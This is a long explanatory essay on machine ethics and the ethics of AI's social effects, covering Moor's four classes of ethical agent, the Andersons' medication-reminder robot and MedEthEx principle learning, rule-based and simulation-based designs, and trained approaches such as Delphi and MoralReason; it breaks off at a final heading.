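# Machine ethics and the ethics of AI's social effects: whether machines can be moral agents, and how the research is divided

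## What the two kinds of research ask

Machine ethics is research on how to make artificial systems act morally, and on whether such systems could be moral agents, meaning beings whose actions can be morally right or wrong. Other research studies how AI systems affect people, groups and institutions, such as whether a hiring program disadvantages women or how facial recognition cameras affect privacy. This second kind has no established name, and "social-domain AI ethics" is only a convenient label. Both kinds belong to the ethics of artificial intelligence, a young branch of applied ethics, and they often concern the same machines.

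### A robot that brings the medicine

Around 2010, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Anderson programmed Nao, a toddler-sized humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics, to remind patients to take their medication. According to *Robot Be Good* in Scientific American, the robot can find a patient, bring the medicine, talk with the patient and e-mail an overseer, typically a physician, if the patient does not comply. In a care home, the robot might bring a tablet to an adult resident of sound mind who refuses to take it.

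When should the robot report her refusal to a nurse? Reporting at once, or repeatedly reminding her, overrides a decision that is hers to make, but if the robot waits too long, she may be harmed or miss the drug's benefits. The Andersons treated this as a conflict between three duties (to secure the medicine's benefit, to prevent the harm of going without it, and to respect the patient's autonomy), and their robot resolves it with a principle that a learning program drew from cases people had already judged. Care for the elderly raises many such conflicts. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Misselhorn (2022) asks how obtrusively a care system should remind somebody to eat or drink, how long it should wait before alerting relatives when a person has stopped moving, and whether it should monitor the user constantly.

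Suppose that the robot waits, the nurse hears nothing, and the resident falls ill. Could the robot itself be to blame? We could first blame the physician, who estimated how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon, the programmers, who chose the method, or the home, which decided to use the machine. But none of them decided at that moment not to tell the nurse, and the Andersons wanted robots to apply principles precisely because programmers cannot foresee every case. Whether a robot can be blamed at all depends on what kind of thing it is, and a better rule for sending e-mails would not answer that question.

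Research on AI's social effects examines how using the robot affects patients, staff and the distribution of care. A robot that reports every refused dose at the right moment could still deprive residents of the few minutes of conversation that came with a nurse's medicine round. It might free nurses for harder work, or give the home a reason to employ fewer of them. Poorer homes might come to rely on robots while richer ones advertise human carers. Finding out which of these things happen requires observing actual homes. *When Should We Use Care Robots?* (Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, 2015) treats analysing how different robots affect the values at stake in different care practices as a main task of care-robot ethics.

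A researcher can answer one of these questions and leave the others open. Someone who is certain that no robot can deserve blame still has to program a time for the e-mail, and a finding that residents became lonelier after the robots arrived does not show whether a robot can do wrong.

### AI as a subject and as an object of ethics

The standard way philosophers mark this division is to separate issues that arise with AI systems as objects, meaning tools that humans make and use, from the ethics of AI systems as subjects, meaning ethics for the systems themselves. "Subject" here has roughly its grammatical sense of the one that acts. Vincent Müller uses this distinction in the 2020 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*. He puts privacy, manipulation, opacity, bias, human-robot interaction, employment and the effects of autonomy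 under objects, and machine ethics and artificial moral agency under subjects. A possible future superintelligence has its own heading.

The medication robot is a subject when someone asks when it ought to report or whether it can be to blame, and an object when someone asks how its use affects the home. The distinction classifies questions, so the same machine can be both subject and object. Müller points out that his discussion of human use would apply equally well if AI were merely the latest form of automation, with no intelligence or other mental properties. A study of how the robot affects nurses' working hours therefore doesn't need a theory of mind, but a study of whether the robot deserves blame may well need one.

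The two kinds of research overlap. Müller discusses responsibility for harm on both sides of his own division, both in connection with autonomous weapons, which he classes as tools, and under artificial moral agents. Similarly, a rule for how long a care robot should keep the recordings it makes around the building governs the machine's conduct, but it is equally a matter of the residents' privacy.

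### Agents, patients and two kinds of responsibility

A moral agent is a being whose actions can be morally right or wrong, and on most accounts it can also bear responsibility for them. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong and whose interests count morally. The resident who refuses her tablet is both. Simple animals that feel pain but cannot make justified choices are patients but not agents, as Müller notes. Philosophers normally assume that every agent is also a patient, but a robot that could do wrong and could not itself be wronged would be an exception.

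"Artificial moral agent" means a machine built to take moral considerations into account when it acts, whether or not it is a moral agent in the full sense. Several authors take the word "agent" from software engineering, where it doesn't imply rights or responsibilities. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether artificial moral agents exist comes from people using the term in both the weaker and the full sense.

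Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame for an action. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders use "accountability" to mean being the source of a morally good or bad action, whether or not blame is fitting. In their sense, the robot that stayed silent might be accountable for the failure but not blameworthy, and the reasonable response would be to correct it or take it out of service. James Moor suggested a similar remedy in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), writing that we could hold such robots causally responsible for what they do and repair them if they malfunction. Causal responsibility requires less than accountability, since a burst pipe is causally responsible for a flood without having performed a morally bad action.

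In law and policy, "accountability" usually refers instead to who must answer for an outcome. Müller quotes a 2017 report from Germany's transport ministry, under which accountability in automated driving shifts from the motorist to the manufacturers and operators of the systems and to the bodies that make infrastructure, policy and legal decisions. The list includes only people and organisations, not the car itself.

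### Moor's four classes of ethical agent

In 2006 Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, proposed a classification that writers on machine ethics still use. It grades agents by how large a part morality plays in how they work.

| Class | What puts an agent in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact agent | Its actions have good or bad consequences, whether or not anyone intended them | A digital watch that helps its owner arrive on time |
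| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built moral considerations, usually safety or security, into it | A cockpit device that warns pilots when the ground is near |
| Explicit ethical agent | It represents moral considerations and reasons with them | The robots of Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before acting |
| Full ethical agent | It is an explicit agent and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will | A normal adult human |

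Intentionality, in the last row, is the philosophers' word for the way thoughts and wishes are about something. The two lower classes include bad agents as well as good ones. Moor counts a computer that a virus has configured to send spam as an implicit unethical agent. A program with the millennium bug, which reads dates after 2000 as earlier than late twentieth-century dates, had good effects until 2000 and bad ones afterwards.

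The step from implicit to explicit ethical agents matters most to machine ethics. Moor describes it as the difference between acting *according to* ethics and acting *from* ethics. The cockpit alarm sounds when it should, and its designers had the passengers' safety in mind, but the device does not represent that safety or weigh it against anything else. An explicit agent identifies the morally relevant features of a situation and can reasonably resolve conflicts between its principles. Misselhorn compares Moor's distinction with Kant's distinction between conforming to duty and acting from duty. She adds that no artificial system could meet Kant's standard, because it has neither a will nor inclinations that might conflict with the moral law.

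Misselhorn also doubts that the two lower classes contain agents at all. The moral quality of a watch comes from how people use it, and that of a cash machine comes entirely from its designers. For such devices, she prefers Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's term "operational morality", which does not imply agency. Her objection to the word "agent" seems right, but it does little to weaken the classification, which still distinguishes four things people mean when they call a machine ethical.

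The medication robot is harder to place than the watch. It is clearly an ethical-impact agent. The Andersons said that, to their knowledge, it was the first robot to rely on an ethical principle to determine its actions, which would make it an explicit agent. But it chooses among very few options, and Moor's definition requires sensitive judgements across a variety of situations. As late as 2009 he called a sophisticated explicit ethical robot "futuristic". The medication robot fits two remarks Moor had made in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007): that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree, and that one agent can fall into several classes.

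Moor advised researchers to aim for explicit agents, because he thought full agency was too ambitious, at least for now, and implicit agents were not ambitious enough. His classes also show how much researchers have to assume about a machine to study each question. To ask when the robot should report a refusal, they need to assume at most an explicit agent. To ask whether it deserves blame, they have to consider the features of a full agent, and they disagree about whether an agent needs those features or only has to behave in the right way. To ask how the robot affects the care home, they need to assume only that it has an impact. The classification is also still used outside philosophy. Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

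### How the two traditions began

In 1987 the science writer Mitchell Waldrop called in *AI Magazine* for a theory and practice of machine ethics. He argued, as Génova, Moreno and González (2023) recount in *Machine Ethics*, that intelligent machines would embody values, assumptions and purposes whether or not their programmers consciously intended them. One can respond to this by trying to give machines better values, which is roughly what machine ethicists went on to do, or by looking for unintended values in machines already in use, which is roughly what social-domain researchers did.

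Machine ethics became an organised field through the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In 2004 the Andersons and a colleague presented a paper on its theoretical foundations, mostly utilitarian, at an AAAI workshop. The AAAI held a symposium on machine ethics in 2005, and UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot* credits the Andersons with organising the first international conference on the subject that year. In 2009 Wallach and Allen published *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong*, which became a reference work. They arranged machines along two independent dimensions, autonomy and sensitivity to values, ranging from operational morality at the low end, through many grades of "functional morality", to full moral agency at the high end. Génova and colleagues observe that, despite its subtitle, the book does not offer a method for programming moral algorithms.

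Research on social effects is related to the older field of computer ethics, on which Deborah Johnson published a textbook in 1985. The research grew rapidly in the 2010s, when machine-learning systems, which find patterns in large bodies of data, became successful enough for firms and public bodies to use them in decisions about people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* lists cases that drew attention to bias, including racial bias in judging loan applicants' creditworthiness, described in a 2015 publication, and gender bias in hiring, described in a 2018 one. Privacy became a pressing subject because the same systems needed personal data and made it more valuable. The research also covered labour, because of the old fear that automation destroys jobs. Statements of ethical principles for designing AI systems also began to appear, such as the Asilomar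 AI Principles and the Barcelona Declaration, both from 2017.

The change shows in Müller's own survey, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. In the 2026 revision he writes that the ethics of AI traditionally had "an unhealthy obsession with individual choice", and he describes a newer focus on race, gender, the environment, global justice and threats to democracy. He also judges that AI now has a clearly visible effect on the labour market, which it did not have in 2020. Machine ethics shares one of his ten main headings with moral status and responsibility.

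### What authors mean by "machine ethics"

None of these names has a fixed meaning. Moor noted that his subject was called "robot ethics", "machine ethics" and "computational ethics", and he chose "robot ethics" because it suggests artificial agency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same term in nearly the opposite sense, for the study of how human beings design, construct and use robots, which treats AI as an object of ethics rather than a subject.

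The term "machine ethics" varies more in breadth. In 2011 Susan Anderson gave it the fairly narrow goal of creating a machine that guides its behaviour by an ideal ethical principle or set of principles. In 2007 she and Michael Anderson had described its concern as ensuring that machines behave acceptably toward their users, and Müller objects that this might include mere product safety. Misselhorn distinguishes a narrow sense, about which moral standards to put into machines, from a wide one that also asks whether such machines are desirable and how they might change human social life. In the wide sense, some of the medication robot's effects on a care home are a topic in machine ethics after all. Some authors use the term for all of AI ethics, and in 2020 Müller complained that it was often unclear whether it meant the whole field or a part of it. A survey's title is therefore poor evidence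 of which questions it covers, and a reader has to check whether it discusses how machines should behave, what they are, or how they affect people.

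## Programming a machine with explicit moral principles

An explicit ethical agent, in Moor's sense, represents moral considerations, so its designers have to decide where those representations come from. In 2005 Allen, Smit and Wallach distinguished top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs. In a top-down design, people translate existing moral knowledge, such as a theory or a professional code, into instructions for the machine. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns how to act from examples that people have labelled. In a hybrid design, people might fix the duties in advance while the machine learns from examples how to balance them.

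Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, describe the risks of top-down and bottom-up approaches. A top-down machine is predictable because it follows predetermined guidelines, but people rarely state their moral knowledge in enough detail for concrete cases, and whoever interprets it for the machine can lose or distort some of it. A bottom-up machine may learn the wrong rules, or fail on cases its training examples didn't cover.

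The Andersons, who built the medication robot, began with a top-down design. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes JEREMY, a program that applies Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, on which the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure for everyone affected. For each person, the user estimates how pleasant an action would be, from 2 to −2, and how likely that effect is, at 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the results. An action with a 0.8 chance of pleasing one person somewhat (1) and a 0.2 chance of greatly displeasing another (−2) scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4.

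The arithmetic worked, but most ethicists reject the theory because it can permit violations of individual rights, such as killing one person to save five. The Andersons turned instead to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have several *prima facie* duties, each of which a stronger duty can override. Ross offered only intuition for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case, so the Andersons tried to derive a procedure from experts' judgements.

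### Learning a principle from four cases

Their program MedEthEx advises on one kind of dilemma. A health worker has recommended a treatment, a competent adult patient has refused it, and the worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The choice involves three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy.

An expert scores both options on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if it is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't. A refusal is fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner obstacles such as pain or irrational fear. The dilemma has 18 possible cases under these scales.

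In one of them, a patient's long-standing religious beliefs lead him to refuse an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. Trying again to persuade him scores +2, +2 and −1 on the three duties, and accepting his refusal scores −2, −2 and +2. Subtracting the first set from the second gives the advantage of accepting, which is −4, −4 and +3. The experts would accept his refusal because the decision is fully autonomous and concerns his own body.

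The Andersons gave the program this case and three others, each with the experts' answer. The program then used inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces logical rules. The correct option's advantages over the wrong one on each duty, expressed as numbers, form a positive example, and the same numbers with their signs reversed form a negative example. The program starts from a principle under which every option is preferable to every other. It raises the minimum advantage required on each duty until the principle excludes the negative examples, and adds another clause whenever the principle would otherwise exclude a positive example. An option is preferable if its advantages meet all the minimums in at least one clause.

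| Clause | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy | Training case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any | at least +3 | Antibiotic refused on religious grounds: accept |
| 2 | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 | Medicine for mild symptoms refused because of false rumours: accept |
| 3 | at least +1 | any | at least −2 | Life-prolonging chemotherapy refused by a patient who denies having cancer: try again |
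| 4 | any | at least +3 | at least −2 | Safe surgery on a facial growth refused, apparently from depression: try again |

The first clause needs a minimum of +3 because the wrong option has an advantage of +2 on autonomy in the chemotherapy and surgery cases, and a lower minimum would have allowed it. Under the four clauses, a health worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would do any harm or sacrifice a large benefit.

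A simpler design would give each duty a fixed weight and add up the scores, as the Andersons' earlier program W.D. did. Anderson and colleagues considered such weights not expressive enough, and two of their training cases prove it. In the chemotherapy case, trying again scores +2 on harm, +2 on benefit and −2 on autonomy, so the weights for harm and benefit together must exceed the weight for autonomy. In the antibiotic case, the weight for autonomy must exceed four thirds of the other two combined, so no set of positive weights can satisfy both cases.

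The learned principle gives the expected answer in the remaining 14 cases. This is a modest success, because the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and the project's own ethicist supplied both the training answers and the expected ones. The result shows that a short rule can capture one consistent view of the dilemma, but not that ethicists in general would agree with it.

The clauses also cover combinations of scores that nobody examined. Anderson and colleagues call this extension somewhat speculative. Clause 2 would even make an option preferable when it is one point worse on harm, one point worse on autonomy and no better on benefit. None of the 18 cases has those scores, so the fault doesn't affect any of them.

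### The resident who refuses her tablet

The Andersons reused the principle in EthEl, an eldercare program that reminds patients to take their medicine. They treated notifying the overseer as the counterpart of trying again. The overseer first enters when the medicine is due, how much harm a missed dose could do and how many hours that harm would take to peak. The program raises the scores for notifying as the hours pass, and notifies the overseer when that is the better action under the principle.

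Suppose a care-home resident refuses a blood pressure tablet. The scores in this table are illustrative and do not come from the Andersons. Each set gives the scores for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, in that order.

| Situation | Tell the nurse | Accept the refusal | Advantage of telling | Option selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning; she wrongly believes she has already taken it | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +2, −2 | Accept |
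| Evening; same mistaken belief | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | +2, +2, −2 | Tell the nurse |
| Evening; she understands the risk and dislikes the side effects | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +2 | +2, +2, −3 | Accept |

In the morning, telling the nurse satisfies none of the clauses. It has no advantage on harm, which rules out clause 3, and its advantage on benefit is +2, less than the +3 that clause 4 requires. Accepting has the reverse advantages, 0, −2 and +2, and satisfies clause 2. By evening the missed dose has become harmful, so telling the nurse satisfies clause 3.

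In the last row only one number has changed, from +1 to +2, because her refusal is now fully autonomous. Telling the nurse is three points worse on autonomy, and no clause allows a difference that large. The robot would stay silent even if the missed dose could kill her, just as the health worker should accept the refusal of the antibiotic. This may be the right way to treat a lucid adult, but it depends on knowing why she refused, and the overseer's entries cover only timing and harm.

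### Writing rules and checking them

Other top-down designs use rules stated in a formal logic instead of scores. Deontic logic, which philosophers developed for reasoning about norms, has symbols for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. A designer could forbid the care robot to report a competent resident's refusal, but require it to report when the missed dose is dangerous and the resident has mistaken the tablet for another. In classical logic these rules could contradict each other, because new information never cancels a conclusion. A non-monotonic logic lets a program withdraw a conclusion when it learns something new. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) recommends such logics because ethical rules are generally default rules, which allow exceptions.

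The main attraction of this approach is that a program can prove the robot never breaks a stated rule. A model checker does this by working through the possible states of the system, and a theorem prover does it by deriving the conclusion from a logical description of the robot. Trials, including the Andersons' tests on sample cases, cannot prove this because they always leave some situations out.

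Costantini (2020) explains in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* that proofs before deployment are still not enough, because there can be too many combinations of circumstances to check and a system that learns may adopt goals its designers never examined. She therefore proposes that the system also check itself while it runs. The designer writes a condition that must hold over some period and, if useful, a countermeasure to take if the condition fails. For the care robot, the condition might be that every refusal of a critical medicine is reported within an hour, and the countermeasure would be an immediate call to the nurse.

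Costantini acknowledges that checks before deployment and checks during operation both examine only the behaviours that the designer has specified. A care robot could follow its reporting rule and still frighten residents into taking their tablets if nobody had thought to forbid that.

Rules can also conflict. ETHAN, a system that Dennis and colleagues described in 2016, deals with conflicts between civil air navigation regulations. It relates the regulations to four principles in a fixed order: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage yourself, do not damage property. It looks for the course of action that violates these principles least. The ranking settles a choice between harming a person and damaging a fence, but it helps less when every available course endangers people.

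### Winfield's robots and the hole in the floor

The roboticist Alan Winfield had his robots predict the outcome of each action. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2014, one robot moved through a space with a hole in the floor and had to work out how to intervene when a second robot, standing in for a human, might fall in. Tolmeijer and colleagues classify the design as top-down and consequentialist, meaning that it judges actions by their outcomes.

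The central component is a "consequence engine", an internal simulation of the robot and its surroundings that the robot uses to estimate the outcome of an action before acting. A separate safety and ethical layer evaluates the predicted outcomes by rules that closely resemble Asimov's laws of robotics, which put human safety before obedience and obedience before the robot's own survival. The team tested each law in an experiment.

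This design doesn't need a specific rule such as "if a human walks towards a hole, block the way". The robot can find that manoeuvre by simulating it, and could find a different one if the hole were somewhere else. The care robot could similarly simulate the next few hours with and without a message to the nurse. But predicting how a resident will react when the nurse arrives is much harder than predicting the path of a small robot across a floor, and a wrong prediction leads to a wrong choice however good the rules are.

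Two later projects extended the work. Dennis and colleagues wrote a language for building consequence engines whose behaviour a model checker can verify. Their example system adds up the possible unethical outcomes and minimises the number of people harmed. Vanderelst and Winfield let the robot standing in for the human choose between two destinations, one of them dangerous.

If two people approach the hole from opposite sides and the robot can reach only one in time, counting the people harmed gives no reason to choose either, because both rescues have the same predicted result. If the robot repeated the simulation as it moved, small changes in position could make first one rescue look better and then the other, and the robot might turn back and forth until it was too late for both. A designer can prevent this by requiring the robot to complete the first rescue it starts, but that rule doesn't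 come from the simulation.

### What the survey of implementations found

Tolmeijer and colleagues wanted to know how typical such systems were. They searched eight library databases, followed up related work, and kept publications that focused mainly on ethical behaviour and described a system in enough detail to build it. This left 49 papers describing 48 machines. They classified each by its ethical theory, by non-technical choices such as the type of design and the method of evaluation, and by its technology. Two philosophers and a computer scientist judged the ethical theory but could not agree on four papers.

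About half of the proposals used a single type of ethical theory, most often one based on duties or consequences. Only two papers implemented pure particularism, the view that no general rule fits every situation, and none relied on virtue ethics alone. Most designs were top-down, and a little less than a quarter combined top-down and bottom-up approaches. The survey counts the Andersons' systems with learned principles as hybrids. Only about a tenth of the papers used a pure learning approach. Because the survey covered only explicit ethical theories, this figure does not show how common learned moral behaviour was in AI as a whole.

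The evaluations were weak. More than half of the papers offered no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios or a statement that the results looked reasonable. Of the others, about half tested the system against an outside standard and the rest gave a formal proof.

Each outside standard for judging a machine's ethics has a flaw. Lay opinion varies between cultures and has endorsed slavery, experts disagree among themselves, and the law doesn't cover most everyday conduct. A proof shows that a machine meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. The field also had no shared benchmarks, and few authors published their code, so nobody could tell whether one ethical machine was better than another.

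### Where explicit systems fail

People make many of the moral judgments before the program starts. Only 27% of the surveyed machines processed their input automatically, and the rest needed a person to prepare the case in some way. In MedEthEx, that person must decide whether a patient who believes false rumours is making an autonomous decision, and whether losing a few months of life counts as some harm or severe harm. The program then only has to subtract and compare the resulting scores. The Andersons built an adviser first partly because human users could supply this information. A robot in a care home would have to get it from its cameras and microphones.

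Every method of resolving conflicts between duties requires a further moral judgement. A designer who writes exceptions into a rule may make it extremely long, and one who ranks the rules has to justify the order. Adding up consequences requires a measure of well-being, and Tolmeijer and colleagues note that the choice of measure can change the answer. Combining two theories doesn't avoid the problem, since they may recommend different actions.

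The Andersons' answer was to rely on cases where experts agree. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe a more general program that helps ethicists develop principles for any field and find out why cases seem to conflict. If an ethicist enters two cases with identical scores and opposite verdicts, the program detects the contradiction. Unless one verdict is a mistake, the cases must differ in some way that the scores don't capture, so the ethicist has to add a duty or widen a scale. In their example, a car's computer may take control from the driver. In one case, the driver starts to brake for a bale of hay, but a vehicle close behind would hit the car if it braked suddenly. This case required a wider scale for harm to people than the earlier cases did.

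This procedure helps when ethicists have described a case too crudely, but it can't settle a dispute between people who agree on the description and disagree about which duty matters more. Anderson and Anderson conclude that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. But Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that a decision not to act is also a moral decision. For example, if the robot at the resident's bedside tells nobody, it has in effect accepted her refusal.

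Tolmeijer and colleagues add that such difficulties matter less in practice than in philosophy, since extreme dilemmas are rare and people largely agree about ordinary conduct. This is a fair defence of a machine with a narrow task, but it is weaker for one in a care home, where it is ordinary for a resident to refuse medication and the refusal can still bring duties into conflict.

Unforeseen situations are the hardest to guard against. In the car example, after the first four training cases, one clause of the learned principle makes an option preferable if it is at least one point better at staying in lane, however badly it does on the other duties. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian. If the system took control and held the lane, the car would hit the pedestrian, yet this option satisfies the clause. Letting the driver swerve satisfies another clause because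 it prevents a collision, so the principle ranks each option above the other. An ethicist could force the program to revise its clauses by entering this case, but someone would have to think of the case first.

### What became of the approach

Researchers continued to develop explicit systems after most of those in the survey had appeared. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) applied the case-based method to a simulated robot and a physical one. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues drew their cases from several ethical frameworks because there is no agreed moral theory.

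By 2026, however, the AI systems that most people consult are large language models, which learn their moral responses mainly through training and contain no list of clauses like MedEthEx's. Proposals for care robots have moved in the same direction. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* describes a robot with a private, locally hosted language model and a simulation of its surroundings, which would help it predict a patient's needs in an emergency. The simulation has a similar purpose to Winfield's consequence engine, but it would draw on text, images and movement data, and human partners would constantly evaluate the robot.

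Explicit rules can also constrain a system that learns, though somebody still has to write them. Costantini describes a "restraining bolt" that limits what a machine learns from rewards so that its actions obey rules written in temporal logic, a logic for statements about what happens over time.

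## Training a machine to make moral judgements

Designers can train a machine to make moral judgements instead of writing its principles by hand. They can reward good conduct, show the machine many human verdicts on particular cases, or train a language model on principles written in ordinary prose. People still make moral choices under each method when they set the rewards, decide whose verdicts to collect, or draft the principles. But they usually can't read what the machine has learned the way they could read MedEthEx's clauses.

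### Rewards and constraints

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. At each step it takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its policy, the rule that selects an action in each state, to collect as much total reward as possible. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews several dozen papers on making such programs behave ethically. In most of them, researchers changed the reward or the policy, and in many they added a reward for ethical conduct to the reward for doing the task.

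One research team used a "public civility game", in which rubbish blocks an agent's way to its goal. The agent can throw the rubbish at other agents or make a detour to a bin. Suppose, for illustration, that the detour reduces the task reward by 3 points and throwing rubbish carries a penalty of 5. The agent learns to use the bin. If the designer moves the bin further away, so that the detour reduces the reward by 6, the agent learns to throw the rubbish, because the penalty is now smaller than the reward it would lose by making the detour.

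A designer who doesn't want a program to trade misconduct for reward can impose a constraint, which rules out certain actions or states however much reward they would bring. Some designers also require the program to respect the constraint while it is still learning. A care robot would need to meet this requirement, because its errors would harm residents if it learned by trial and error when to report a refused dose.

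Rewards can also be too simple for the moral problem. No set of fixed positive weights can satisfy the Andersons' antibiotic and chemotherapy cases, so any reward that just adds up weighted scores for harm, benefit and autonomy would fail on them.

With inverse reinforcement learning, the designer does not have to set the reward values. The program observes an expert at work and infers a reward function that would explain the expert's choices. A care robot could observe when nurses report refusals. But if the nurses report late because the home is short of staff, the robot may learn to treat the delay as part of good care.

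Vishwanath and colleagues found it hard to see many of the experiments as specifically about ethics. In two papers, a program learned to play "vegan Pac-Man", in which eating the ghosts counts as unethical, and in another, a robot chef learned to cook meals its owner would like. Research teams rarely used the same test setting, and they generally compared an ethical program with one that ignored ethics rather than one that followed a rival theory. Most did not specify who had decided what was right. These experiments show that reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that a designer has defined as good, but they provide little evidence about whether that definition is sound.

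### Rewarding a language model's reasoning

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) used moral rewards to train a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They wanted to know whether a model could learn an ethical theory from some cases and apply it to others. They started with 680 two-option scenarios that human annotators had disagreed about. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned through each scenario as a utilitarian, as a deontologist (who asks what our duties are) and as a virtue ethicist (who asks what an action would reveal about our character). An and Du treated its choices as the correct answers for each theory.

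An and Du kept 171 scenarios on which three moral theories disagreed. In one scenario, a wounded enemy soldier cannot fight but soon will be able to. The utilitarian answer was to kill him, and the answer under the other two theories was to refuse. An and Du used 119 scenarios to train three copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, each on a different theory, and reserved 50 for testing.

A response earned 3 points for choosing the option that matched the theory, lost 1 point for choosing the other, and lost 3 points if its choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each keyword associated with the theory, to a maximum of 2. The model wrote four responses to each scenario, and the training algorithm made those with above-average rewards more likely.

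| Response | Choice | Keywords | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching option, seven keywords | +3 | +2 | 5 |
| Matching option, no keywords | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Other option, seven keywords | −1 | +2 | 1 |
| Unclear choice, no keywords | −3 | 0 | −3 |

The average is 1.5, so the first two responses become more likely and the others less likely. The right vocabulary cannot make up for the wrong choice, but a response with the right choice and the right vocabulary can earn the full reward even if the reasoning that connects them is poor.

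On the 50 unseen scenarios, utilitarian training raised the model's utilitarian score from 0.207 to 0.964. The deontological score rose from 0.207 to 0.657 halfway through training and then declined. Training on virtue ethics did not improve the model's score, perhaps because the untrained model already favoured it, scoring 0.586.

An and Du calculated how often the model chose the options that each theory endorsed, then used a formula called softmax to turn the three results into scores that add up to 1. The scores are therefore not percentages of cases. Softmax has a setting, the temperature, that determines how much it magnifies differences. At a temperature of 1, even a model that always followed one theory and never the other two would score only 0.576 for that theory, so An and Du must have used a lower temperature, which makes the shift look larger.

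Even so, the utilitarian result is evidence that the model learned something it could apply to new cases, namely how to make the kind of choices Claude Sonnet 4 attributed to a utilitarian. The same procedure produced one model that leans towards killing the wounded soldier and another that leans towards sparing him, and it provides no way to determine which is right.

### Delphi and the average verdict

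Supervised learning starts with cases that people have already judged. The program predicts a verdict for each case, and the training algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the human verdict more likely next time. The best-known system trained this way to make moral judgements is Delphi, which researchers mainly from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington introduced in a 2021 preprint. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version.

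The researchers combined four datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. Most of the judgements came from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. They then used the collection to train a language model that had already been trained to answer common-sense questions, because moral judgements often depend on how the world works. For example, to judge whether somebody may ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin, the model needs information about electricity.

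Delphi takes a short description and returns a short verdict. It classed "killing a bear" as wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" as okay and "killing a bear to please a child" as wrong. Its verdicts matched the crowdworkers' on 92.8% of the judgements held out of its training data, compared with 79.5% for the general-purpose model GPT-4 and 60.2% for the older GPT-3.

Part of Delphi's lead may come from familiarity with the format and with these judges. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when its prompt included some worked examples. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only a thousandth of its training examples, which suggests that the underlying model had already learned much of what the test measures.

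Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi has serious failings, including limited cultural awareness and a tendency towards pervasive social biases. Such failings are likely in a system that generalises from the judgements of one fairly uniform group. The test cannot reveal them when the same group also supplied the answers.

Zeerak Talat and colleagues responded to the preprint with a more basic objection, that averaged verdicts are not ethics. The Norm Bank records what some people think is wrong, but a user who types in a situation and reads "it's wrong" receives a moral ruling, which no number of opinions can establish.

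Combining verdicts can also produce a position that nobody holds. Suppose three people agree that a care robot should report a refused dose exactly when the medicine is critical and the resident is confused. The first thinks both conditions are met, the second thinks only the medicine is critical, and the third thinks only the resident is confused. Two of the three then believe the medicine is critical and two believe the resident is confused, but two also oppose reporting. A machine that learned the most common answer to each question would judge that both conditions are met but that the robot should not report, which contradicts the rule all three people accept.

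Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi describes the judgements of particular people, and that they published the data without necessarily endorsing it. They also argue that a large set of examples leaves less room for researchers' own values than a short list of rules does. They trace their method to John Rawls, who proposed looking for common patterns in many people's judgements of cases in 1951. Rawls later added that principles of justice must sometimes override widely held judgements. Philosophers call this mutual correction of principles and judgements reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi covers only the part that starts from judgements, and they recommend combining it with explicit constraints.

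This reply is convincing if people use Delphi to study opinion, but much weaker if they use it for advice, because then they need the principles it lacks. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare such systems to a program that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. The program would repeat people's common errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, so nobody would call it good at mathematics.

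### Constitutions and model specifications

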